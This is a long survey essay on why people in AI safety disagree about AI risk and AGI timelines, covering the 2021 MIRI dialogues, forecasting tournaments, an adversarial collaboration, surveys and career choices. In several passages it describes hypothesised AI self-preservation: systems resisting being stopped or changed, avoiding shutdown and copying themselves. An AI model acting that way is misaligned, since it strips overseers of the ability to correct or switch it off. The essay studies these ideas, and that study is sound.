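Mechanize's founders had much the same opinions in March 2025 as in April, and had already made them public. Open Philanthropy's grants supported them while they worked at Epoch, and JWS named Barnett one of the "Forum Posters of the Year" in *JWS's Shortform*. People became angry with them when they started the company. Barnett reported being called a traitor and Erdil did not, although Erdil expected AI to transform the economy about 20 years later than Barnett did.

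Epoch also kept its main funder. Open Philanthropy gave it $8.5 million in April, the month Mechanize launched, and has given about $26 million more since becoming Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy may have decided on the April grant before the launch, and Mechanize's three founders had left Epoch by the time of the later grants. Still, the increase in support makes it unlikely that the funder was determined to punish Epoch for its staff's timelines.

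Attitudes to risk probably mattered more in this dispute than predictions of when advanced AI would arrive. Critics compared Mechanize to Anthropic, which was also founded by people with links to effective altruism and had also made AI more capable. Anthropic still has many supporters in the community, perhaps because its leaders say they fear the technology they are building, while Mechanize's founders wanted it sooner.

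People with long timelines seem to lose some respect, and a few may leave. The reaction to Mechanize could make things harder for those who stay. A funder who remembers it may hesitate to fund an applicant who expects AGI in 2045, even one who worries about AI and has no plans to start a company. Nobody has yet shown that a funder turned down such an applicant for that reason.

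## Organised attempts to resolve disagreement about AI risk

In 2025, Besiroglu said that an AI finishing an unfamiliar game would change his mind. This is an example of what rationalists call a *crux*, a claim that someone's opinion depends on. To find one another's cruxes, members of the AI safety community have held long debates, changed how votes work on their main forum, and funded a study that paid people who disagreed to argue for eight weeks. If people disagree mainly because they haven't understood each other, efforts like these should bring their views closer together.

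### Double crux and separate votes

In 2016 Duncan Sabien, who worked at the Center for Applied Rationality in Berkeley, published a LessWrong guide to *double crux*, a technique the centre taught. Suppose two friends disagree about whether governments should pause AI development. They look for another claim they disagree about, where a change of mind would also change either friend's view of the pause. They might discover that she wants a pause because she thinks nobody can tell when an AI is hiding its goals, and that he opposes one because he thinks companies can. They can then look at the research on detecting hidden goals, and whatever they find should bring one of them round to the other's view.

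Gregory Lewis, a doctor involved in effective altruism, objected in 2017 that opinions about hard questions seldom depend on a single claim. The friend who wants a pause probably has several other reasons for it. If she turned out to be wrong about hidden goals, she would be somewhat less sure but might still want a pause.

Since June 2022, LessWrong has let readers cast two separate votes on a comment in any new discussion. One vote is about quality and affects how prominently the comment appears, while the other records only whether the reader agrees. Before the change, a sceptic who lost points could not tell whether readers thought her argument was bad or just disliked her conclusion. Now a comment can score well for quality even if most readers think it is wrong, so an unpopular argument is more likely to stay visible. The agreement score doesn't resolve disagreements by itself, and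 some readers may follow earlier voters because they can see the score before they vote.

### The dialogues of 2021

In September 2021 Yudkowsky began a series of long text conversations with people less pessimistic than he was, and MIRI published the logs from November. Two of his main opponents were Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, and Paul Christiano.

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about whether an AI could do very hard research, such as working out how to make later AIs safe, without becoming dangerous itself. Yudkowsky thought that any system good enough at finding plans that work would pursue outcomes and resist attempts to stop or change it. Ngo accepted that this was likely for AI far beyond human ability, but thought less capable systems might do a great deal of useful research first. Yudkowsky granted that a powerful mind without this tendency was possible in principle, but compared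 building one to building a mind that believes 222 + 222 = 555 and still gets the rest of arithmetic right.

Ngo and Yudkowsky could not agree on what would count as evidence. Ngo asked which successful predictions Yudkowsky's theory of intelligence had made in advance. Yudkowsky compared the theory to thermodynamics, which lets an engineer reject a perpetual-motion machine without finding which part will fail. That answer satisfies only someone who already trusts the theory as much as thermodynamics.

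Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected a gradual build-up, in which the world economy would double in four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They spent a lot of time looking for something to bet on, because both views allowed for similar events over the next few years. They eventually settled on whether an AI could win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

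Christiano also said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from about 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to 50%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky had the better forecast. Christiano had proposed that this should earn Yudkowsky "1 bit" of credit, because Yudkowsky had given the event about twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had trusted the two men equally should now favour Yudkowsky by two to one. This is modest evidence after such a long debate, and Christiano had said that a larger set of bets would have been better. The medal also could not settle whether powerful AI would arrive gradually, because rapid progress in mathematics is compatible with either view.

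### The persuasion tournament

While these debates were about individual views, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, tried to resolve disagreement among many more people. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated the danger from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament had four stages, with participants working alone at first and later discussing their estimates in teams. The organisers rewarded both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

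Disagreement about AI hardly shrank. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the final median forecasts for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 as 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The two groups disagreed much less about other dangers. They often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years but still disagreed about extinction.

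The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to similar answers. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander noted that this had not happened and suspected that the participants had not had a fair chance to persuade each other. Many were new to the arguments for AI risk and had to consider them alongside a dozen other subjects. One participant, Peter McCluskey, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that intelligent people could think AI was overhyped, and was unprepared to argue with them. Another participant remembered that people commented less as the tournament went on.

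### Eight weeks of argument

The institute responded in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study, an *adversarial collaboration* in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The participants were eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people who were worried about AI. The sceptics had all put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. To find the concerned group, the organisers asked for recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and other people who knew the subject.

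The organisers paid participants by the hour for up to ten hours a week. The median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this might be the most important century, and most of them questioned specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with somebody from the other side, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes together.

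The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe counted as existential if humanity went extinct, or if its population stayed below a million or its economy stayed tiny for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

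After eight weeks, every sceptic gave a lower estimate than every member of the concerned group. The concerned group's median fell by five percentage points, but the sceptics seem to have caused little of that drop. Six members of the group lowered their estimates, three of them because governments and the public had started taking AI risk more seriously after GPT-4 came out. Only one cited something close to a sceptic's argument, about how often other species had died out after humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them.

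Such a result is not especially unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported that nobody had, and most of the rest said it was complicated. Many thought they understood the question better afterwards, even if they had kept their original theory.

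### Why the gap remained

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the remaining gap. The simplest was that the groups still did not understand each other. At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. Sceptics could explain why an AI with almost any goal might want to avoid being switched off, and concerned participants could explain why killing everyone would be hard. A few people on each side still felt misunderstood, and being able to list an argument is not the same as finding it persuasive. But the summaries were good enough that misunderstanding probably did not explain the disagreement.

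The researchers then used a quantitative version of double crux to ask whether the groups disagreed because they expected different things from AI in the next few years. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the organisers turned the best ones into questions that would be resolved by 2030. For each question, participants said how likely a "yes" was and how much a "yes" would change their estimate of the risk.

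A good crux has to be uncertain as well as important. For example, a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% might see a 20% chance that some warning sign will appear. He would raise his estimate to 3.37% if it does and lower it to 0.41% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 1%, as consistency requires. Likewise, somebody who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

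One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The concerned group's median probability for this was 25% and the sceptics' was 1%. If it happened, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise tenfold, to 1%. If it did not, the concerned group would worry slightly less. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, which supports Lewis's objection to double crux.

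Several commonly debated questions were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group said that neither American economic growth above 4% a year nor a law requiring companies to test AI before release would change their estimate.

Each group thought the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether its own side would change its mind. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower theirs to 6%, but the median sceptic's would not change. If superforecasters as a group raised their estimate to at least 5%, the median sceptic would raise theirs to 1%. The authors thought participants were mostly treating a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign of new evidence, although it looks like deference. Either way, new evidence may have to convince two separate sets of trusted people before the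 groups agree.

These answers also show how badly people can predict their own changes of mind. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would not affect their estimates much, but some lowered their estimates because of policy during the study. When they spent ten minutes on a question about AI causing two increasingly deadly disasters, the median participant said this would raise the risk to 37%. When they spent about an hour on nearly the same question, the median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate.

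The two groups' forecasts were closer over longer periods. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives very bad within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group's median answer for when AI would replace humans as the main force deciding the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

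The definition of an existential catastrophe also explains some of the gap, since it leaves out many terrible outcomes. One reader who shared the concerned group's worries thought human extinction perhaps a fifth as likely as some extremely bad outcome. But when participants estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was still 32% and the other group's was 1%.

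The two groups still differed in what they accepted as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a cleverer species arrived. If experts chosen by the concerned group agreed that someone had solved alignment in theory, the median member of that group would lower their estimate of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Ngo had run into the same problem with Yudkowsky.

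The study was small, and most cruxes did not clearly rank above others once the authors allowed for chance. Open Philanthropy staff also helped choose who would represent the concerned side, so another funder might have found people with different cruxes. Still, a big gap had already appeared in the larger tournament, which recruited less selectively, so the choice of 22 people is unlikely to have created it.

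### Forecasts that AI has overtaken

Several of the tournament's predictions about AI now look much too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the outcomes of the first 38 settled questions with the forecasts. Three of those questions were about how well language models would do on standard tests.

| What AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
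|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The median expert had expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster had expected it in 2035. Christiano's estimate of under 8% was therefore typical for an expert in 2022, while Yudkowsky's was unusually high.

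Participants in the adversarial collaboration did not expect even a major mathematical result from AI to change their minds much. The concerned group gave a 10% chance, and the sceptics a 20% chance, that by 2030 AI would solve the Collatz conjecture, an open Hilbert problem or a Millennium Prize problem, all famous and very hard. If it did, the median sceptic's estimate of AI risk would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant would become slightly less worried.

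The superforecasters did worse than the experts on all four AI questions above. This is some reason to doubt their forecasts about extinction, though people who underestimate AI's abilities could still be right that humanity will survive them. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the experts were even more overoptimistic than the superforecasters about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. The Forecasting Research Institute also found practically no correlation between how accurate people had been and how dangerous they thought AI was.

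That correlation covers questions about energy and weapons as well as AI, so it could hide a weaker link that applies only to AI. More of the tournament's questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom has said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The sceptics in the smaller study gave their final estimate of 0.12% in May 2023, before most of these surprises, and some may have changed their minds since.

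### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

The adversarial collaboration shows what a few people thought after weeks of study, but most AI researchers have never done anything like it. Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*. About two-thirds were academics, and about a tenth were AI safety researchers.

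The respondents' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that humans can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself, and wanted to build AGI later or never. Still, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which suggests that many in the first group also saw some reason to worry.

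Field then asked how well respondents knew some basic AI safety terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew nothing beyond the name. Among respondents who knew little about *scalable oversight*, which means ways of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 41% believed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

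Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting its premises. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was weak (−0.23), so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the differences in that opinion. Some of the correlation may come from the safety researchers in the sample, most of whom were from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the survey. They would know the vocabulary and worry about AI whether or not one had led to the other.

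A correlation also can't show whether reading about AI risk makes people worry or whether worried people read about it. People might do both because their friends work in AI safety. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they might worry less if they knew more about how these systems work.

The survey included a small experiment that could have shown whether reading changes people's views on AI risk. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three warned about advanced technology, including a passage by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a vivid scenario by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI. Concern rose a little afterwards, but not enough to rule out chance, and the different texts had similar effects. Field took this as a sign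 that people's worldviews are hard to shift. However, respondents read for less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, or roughly 22 for each text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration are better evidence that unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't fully explain scepticism. They had read the case for AI risk, could summarise it accurately and still thought a catastrophe very unlikely. But the organisers chose them because their estimates had stayed low throughout an earlier tournament, so they were probably harder to persuade than most. The typical machine-learning researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence might respond differently to 80 hours of reading.

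### What podcast guests disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied existing interviews instead of recruiting participants. They used language models to break down what guests had said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show. The models sorted the guests' premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, and filled in premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but didn't state.

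The researchers then paired every optimistic conclusion about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different person, which produced 9,182 pairs. In 82% of them, the two conclusions contradicted each other. For these pairs, the researchers used the models to look for *root* disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. If disagreements arose at random, each kind of premise would cause a share of them roughly equal to its share of the arguments.

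| Kind of premise | Share of the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Differing definitions accounted for the small remainder of the disagreement. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do today and that human extinction would be unacceptable, but they predict different outcomes. LeCun thinks AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and that good AI systems will protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, expects AI to rewrite itself and says humanity would get no second chance.

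When guests discussed AI companions, however, the researchers found that disagreements about values and about what counts as a real relationship were more common than expected, although the sample was too small to be sure. Values also mattered more in the quarrel over Mechanize, where Sevilla and his critics disagreed about how long people alive today should wait for the benefits of AI. Podcast guests who debate whether AI will kill everyone may have less reason to bring up such trade-offs.

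Koçak and colleagues consider their result consistent with the adversarial collaboration, since neither study found that people disagreed mainly about morality. This is encouraging in one way, because events can eventually prove a forecast wrong. But none of the five kinds of premise covers the disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues considered most basic, which was about how far to trust a long theoretical argument. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, could agree on every current fact and still differ in how much they trust the same argument.

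The method has other limits. Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no objection to 196 of them, but this tested whether the models had represented the arguments fairly, not whether they had found the right disagreements. The guests were also not replying to one another, so some of the contradictions might disappear in a real conversation once each person had explained what they meant.

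### A code of epistemic norms

In July 2026 Navaie proposed that AI safety researchers follow a common code for making and checking claims. Before publishing, researchers would register their hypotheses and release their data, code and models. They would report failed experiments as well as successful ones, disclose who paid for the work, and claim no more than the evidence supports. At least one independent team would have to try to disprove any major safety claim, and journals would publish the criticism next to the paper. Researchers would also keep an up-to-date list of what they don't know, and mark speculation clearly.

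Researchers could withhold information that would be dangerous to release, but they would have to list what they withheld, explain why, say how a reviewer could get access and state when they would reconsider. This would have answered part of Taylor's 2019 complaint about researchers who said they had secret reasons to expect AGI soon.

The code would mostly have improved details in the studies of disagreement. Field wrote in the survey's abstract that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% was the share who knew it well or fairly well. A hostile reviewer would probably have caught this, and might have asked for a larger experiment before Field suggested that unfamiliarity causes scepticism. The adversarial collaboration already met several of the requirements by naming its funder, publishing its data and code, and discussing its limitations at length. An independent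 team could repeat it with participants whom Open Philanthropy had no part in choosing, to test whether the same cruxes come up.

The code would have done little to close the gap between the two groups. It covers how researchers document and check their claims, but the sceptics and their opponents disagreed about how far to trust an argument even after they had understood it. The code might help more with the evidence both groups said they wanted. If METR announced that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, a sceptic might suspect that the test was too easy or that the evaluators had seen what they expected to see. The finding would be much harder to dismiss if an independent team had tried to refute it and got the same result.

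## Planning a career around short timelines

People leaving university have to choose what to do before sceptics and their opponents agree on when AGI will arrive, so their choice can depend on a forecast that nobody can check yet. A doctorate, for example, often takes five years or more, and would be finished too late to be of much use if AGI arrived around 2030.

### A job or a doctorate

A hypothetical student who wants to make AI safer has to choose between a job and a doctorate. If AGI comes soon, the job will do 3 units of good and the unfinished doctorate none. If AGI comes late, the job will do 1 unit and the doctorate 2. At a 20% chance of early AGI, the job is worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 1.4, and the doctorate is worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, so she should choose the doctorate. At 30%, the two totals swap and she should take the job. They are equal at 25%, so a fairly small change in her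 timeline reverses the decision.

The threshold depends entirely on the payoffs, which are usually guesses.

| What changes in the example | The job is better if the chance of early AGI is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 25% |
| The doctorate is worth 4 if AGI is late | 50% |
| The job is worth only 1.5 if AGI is early | 40% |
| Half a doctorate is still worth 1 if AGI is early | 33% |
| She can start the doctorate later, so the job is worth 1.5 if AGI is late | 14% |

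Two students with the same timeline can therefore make opposite choices without either being irrational. Taking the job can also make sense for a student who thinks early AGI is unlikely, since a one-in-three chance is enough to justify it in most rows of the table.

### The change at 80,000 Hours

In March 2025 the career-advice group 80,000 Hours made a similar choice as an organisation. Its chief executive, Niel Bowerman, announced it on the EA Forum in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (Bowerman, 2025). He called AGI by 2030 "plausible", much sooner than most of the staff would have predicted five years before. The version on the group's own site, *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, adds that there was still time to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled, and that the group could help more people do so.

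AI had been at the top of 80,000 Hours' list of problems since 2016, so the main change was that it would do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI and be choosier about listing such jobs. It would leave its old articles online. About 12 of the 38 episodes on its main podcast feed in 2024 had been about AI, and staff tentatively expected the share to rise to about 80% over the next two years. They acknowledged they were "taking a bet", and did not think everyone should work on AI.

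The forum announcement supported its date with evidence that was largely other people's opinion: a Metaculus forecast, Epoch AI's analysis of the limits on building larger models, the views of people inside AI companies, and a report by a researcher who was about to join the staff. One reader objected that an AI could satisfy the Metaculus question by passing some tests and assembling a model car, without being able to learn a new job or keep a project going for weeks. Bowerman agreed that the question was a mediocre stand-in for AGI, and said he had included it mainly to show how far forecasts had moved. A colleague said the forecast had been about 2057 in March 2022 and had since moved to 2030, a shift of more than 25 years.

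Some objections came from people who did not think AI should crowd out everything else. One, who worked on AI full-time, thought the case for any single top priority was too uncertain for a central organisation to drop the others. Several wanted a separate AI organisation, so that the existing one could keep advising people about global poverty, animal welfare and nuclear war. Others were hurt that the announcement hardly acknowledged people who had built their careers around those problems, and Bowerman apologised for not doing more to soften the blow.

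An organiser at the University of Chicago had been sending new members of a student group to 80,000 Hours for general career advice, but expected to stop. Another forum member said that referring students there would now feel like "a bit of a bait and switch". The best answer was that 80,000 Hours already had strong views about AI, and that students could decide better if it stated them openly.

The change could also backfire by putting off people who would later support work on AI. One forum member found 80,000 Hours while searching for ways to do good, and would have skipped a site about AI. This person later translated the 80,000 Hours career guide into French and gave more to AI than to any other cause. Staff accepted that they might lose such people, but hoped to attract others who respond to urgency, including older professionals.

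A critic with longer timelines cited the 2022 persuasion tournament, in which most participants thought AI would not transform the world soon. A staff member replied that a lot had happened since 2022. That reply looks stronger now than it did in March 2025, because the forecasters turned out to have badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

Others asked what 80,000 Hours would do if AI stalled. A forum user, untanglerfish, suggested that it publicly commit to returning to a broader focus if, for example, investment in AI fell below a stated level or models failed a stated test by 2030. 80,000 Hours said it would look for signs that it had gone wrong, but its announcement set no such conditions. Arden Koehler, who runs its website, admitted that slow AI progress might damage the group's reputation and therefore its influence, but said it would be better for the world. Koehler later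 answered the charge that the group had declared the search for the best way to do good finished by saying that organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal.

### Where work has the most influence

80,000 Hours argued mainly from how soon AGI might come. In *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor asked how much *leverage* a person's work would have for each possible date, meaning how much it would change the outcome. They argued that longer timelines give the community time to grow and to learn what works. If the community kept growing at 10% to 25% a year, a range they took from effective altruism's history, it would be roughly two to six times as large in 2035 as in 2027. They were replying to the common argument that short timelines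 offer more leverage because few others are working on the problem and AI is more likely to take control.

They also argued that the value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. They compared worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For each year, both estimated the chances that humanity would avoid rule by a tiny group, avoid other catastrophes such as war, give influence to people with good enough values, and then not go wrong in working out what it wanted. The product of the four chances was 0.21 for 2027, 0.27 for 2035 and 0.14 for 2045 on Taylor's estimates, and 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043 on MacAskill's. On Taylor's estimates, cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 world would do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 points in the 2027 world. On MacAskill's, the equivalent cut in the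 2027 world would be about 1.5 points.

MacAskill and Taylor thought researchers and policy specialists who already knew the field could probably meet that threshold and should concentrate on short timelines. They thought donors probably could not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two, and advised them to aim closer to 2035. They suggested that people trying to improve a future in which AI does not take over should tentatively aim for around 2045.

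Yudkowsky had criticised Carlsmith's report for multiplying a chain of guesses. That method does less harm here, because a mistake that affects all three years equally leaves their order unchanged. Taylor's figures are about three to five times as high as MacAskill's, yet both put 2035 first. A mistake that affects only one year can change the order, and MacAskill and Taylor said that 2027 might easily have come first if they had made their estimates on a different day. They argue more convincingly that donors and researchers who share a timeline can still have good reason to plan for different years.

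Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, sorts strategies by how quickly they pay off, and Forethought gives further examples.

| Strategy | Timelines it suits | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside an AI company | Can matter even on very short ones | Delaney |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Short | Forethought |
| US government policy | Nearly all | Delaney |
| Policy in China and in middle-sized powers | Medium and long | Delaney |
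| Gaining skills and seniority, or growing the community | Medium to long | Delaney |
| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or 2045 | Forethought |
| Backing candidates for junior political office | 2035 or 2045 | Forethought |

Delaney thought it was easier to switch from plans for early AGI to plans for late AGI than the reverse, although a movement that takes ten years to build cannot be rushed at the end. Which timeline to plan for also depends on how likely you think catastrophe is. Someone who thinks it is unlikely may expect most of the danger to come from unusually early AGI, and should try to prevent that. Someone who thinks it is almost certain may see hope only if AGI is late, and should prepare for that. Delaney leaned slightly towards short timelines and suggested planning for the 30th percentile, the date by which you give AGI a 30% chance of arriving. Staff at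 AI companies should plan for earlier dates, and teenagers for later ones.

### A master's degree, worked out three ways

Coefficient Giving's *Timelines to what?* applies this reasoning to a two-year master's degree in public policy starting in January 2027. It assumes the degree makes a graduate 40% more effective in each year until 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the graduate would accomplish as much in five years of work as they would have in seven without the degree (5 × 1.4 = 7).

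The author then replaced that deadline with a spread of dates for the most important decisions about AI, with 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032 and 20% in 2033–2036. The rest falls later, when the degree no longer makes a difference. Someone who skips the degree can influence all of the 60% that falls before 2037, for a score of 60. A graduate misses the first 15% but has 1.4 times as much influence over the remaining 45%, for a score of 63, so getting the degree is slightly better.

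Finally, the author assumed that work before 2029 counts three times as much because so few people are doing it. The first 15 points become 45, and skipping the degree wins by 90 to 63. The author had adapted the multiplier from an internal staff survey about a slightly different question, and warned that it could be totally wrong, but any multiplier above 1.2 favours skipping the degree. At a multiplier of three, the degree would have to double a graduate's effectiveness to break even.

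The author had taken four years' leave from a master's degree and would probably not go back. The post did not tell everyone to skip a degree, but it appeared on the blog of the field's largest funder, and people hoping for a grant may take it as a hint to do so.

### Who has changed their plans

Most evidence that people act on such calculations comes from individual stories. Futurism, citing Forbes, reported that Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, left because she feared that AGI might kill her before she graduated. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and had no plans to return to MIT. *No Fate But What We Make*, on the blog elmerdata.ai, reports that Adam Kaufman left Harvard to work at Redwood Research. The blog calls this a "dropout wave" but names only these two students.

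Some people worry about the time college takes for economic reasons rather than out of fear of extinction. In *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, the Harvard alumnus Nikola Jurković argues that if AI will automate your career by 2030, each year at college takes a year off a short working life.

Some people have also changed their savings or family plans because of short timelines. Tangermann, in *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, repeats an Atlantic report that Nate Soares of MIRI had stopped saving for retirement because he did not expect the world to be around. According to accounts on the EA Forum, one person had opted out of workplace pensions, and another had indefinitely put off having a second child after their timeline shortened in 2020, although both parents wanted one. A third was spending two-thirds of the time in San Francisco while their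 spouse and child lived in Boston, and would probably have settled in Boston if AGI had still seemed 30 years away.

One forum member suggested saving in proportion to the chance that transformative AI will not arrive before you retire. If you put that chance at 40%, you would save 40% of the usual amount. But if AI hasn't arrived by then, you will have less than half the money you need. Savings are partly insurance, and people usually insure themselves fully against disasters with much less than a 40% chance of happening.

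The surveys measure how worried students are. In one that elmerdata.ai describes, half of Harvard undergraduates said the risk of extinction from AI was as urgent as pandemics or nuclear war, but this doesn't show how many students left or considered leaving. The stories about Blair and Kaufman don't show this either, because reporters look for students who drop out and have no reason to write about worried students who stay.

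### How urgency selects people

Even a modest tendency for people who expect AGI early to join the field sooner would make the average forecast in the field earlier. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 students who all want to work on AI safety, half expect AGI in 2030 and half in 2045. Each year, 30% of the first half who are still studying take a job in the field, compared with 10% of the second. After a year, 150 from the first half and 50 from the second have joined. The average forecast among all 1,000 students was mid-2037, but among those who joined it is late 2033, although nobody has changed their mind.

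The difference shrinks as the slower students catch up. The first group makes up 67% of those who have joined after five years, and 60% after ten. But AI safety has been growing quickly, so many of its members joined recently, and the effect is strongest among newcomers. If some of the students who are still deciding look to the field for guidance and defer to its average predicted date, they adopt an earlier date, leave university sooner and shift the average further.

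Nobody has measured how large this effect is in AI safety. In small polls, the median forecast for AGI was about 2035 on the EA Forum and 2030 on LessWrong. That gap could come from who joins each site, what people read there or both. Selection can also work the other way. One forum member thought they would make a decent safety researcher but had stayed out, partly because the work "would totally fry my nerves". If short timelines frighten enough people away, the average forecast in the field will move later.

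The people who join first may also be right, since those who read the evidence most carefully could be the quickest to see that AGI is close and to act on it. But newcomers should not assume that the field's average view matches that of everyone who has considered the arguments, because people in the field chose to join it. For the same reason, 80,000 Hours should not rely too heavily on people who chose to work at AI companies. The field's views are also shaped by which research topics let people stay in it.

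### The costs of hurrying

There seem to be no figures on how often short timelines cause burnout. One forum member's timeline shortened by about 20 years within a few months. They compared this to receiving a terminal diagnosis, began counselling and found that antidepressants helped. They were still saving for retirement but gave more parties. Another member had mostly recovered their usual mood but still felt small flashes of sadness every day. When a reader asked 80,000 Hours how it dealt with the effects on anxious young people, a staff member said it had nothing official, though these effects were one reason it did not recommend AI work to everyone.

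People with short timelines also give up projects whose benefits come slowly. One philosopher had assumed there was no time to write another book. He later estimated that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and put the chance of transformative AI arriving within that time at only one in five. The risk that the book would come too late therefore reduced its expected value by only a fifth, far less than he had supposed.

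Forecasts can also change faster than a person can finish a degree, so a student who drops out because of short timelines may soon have reason to re-enroll. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a 2026 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, timelines shortened sharply in early 2025, when new reasoning models impressed researchers, and lengthened again in the second half of the year.

If AGI arrives later than people planned for, the harm to them depends largely on which of their choices they can reverse. A student on leave can return to a master's degree, and someone who skipped a doctorate can still apply at 30. Ten years of missed pension contributions are harder to make up, and a couple who postpone a second child for long enough may not be able to have one.

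## How selection favours some research topics

Some research topics make it much easier for newcomers to stay in AI safety. Funders and employers take less risk on a researcher who can show a working experiment after three months than on one who has spent those months discovering that a problem is harder than it looked. If enough of them choose the first researcher, most of the field could end up working on problems that suit short grants, even if nobody thinks those problems matter most.

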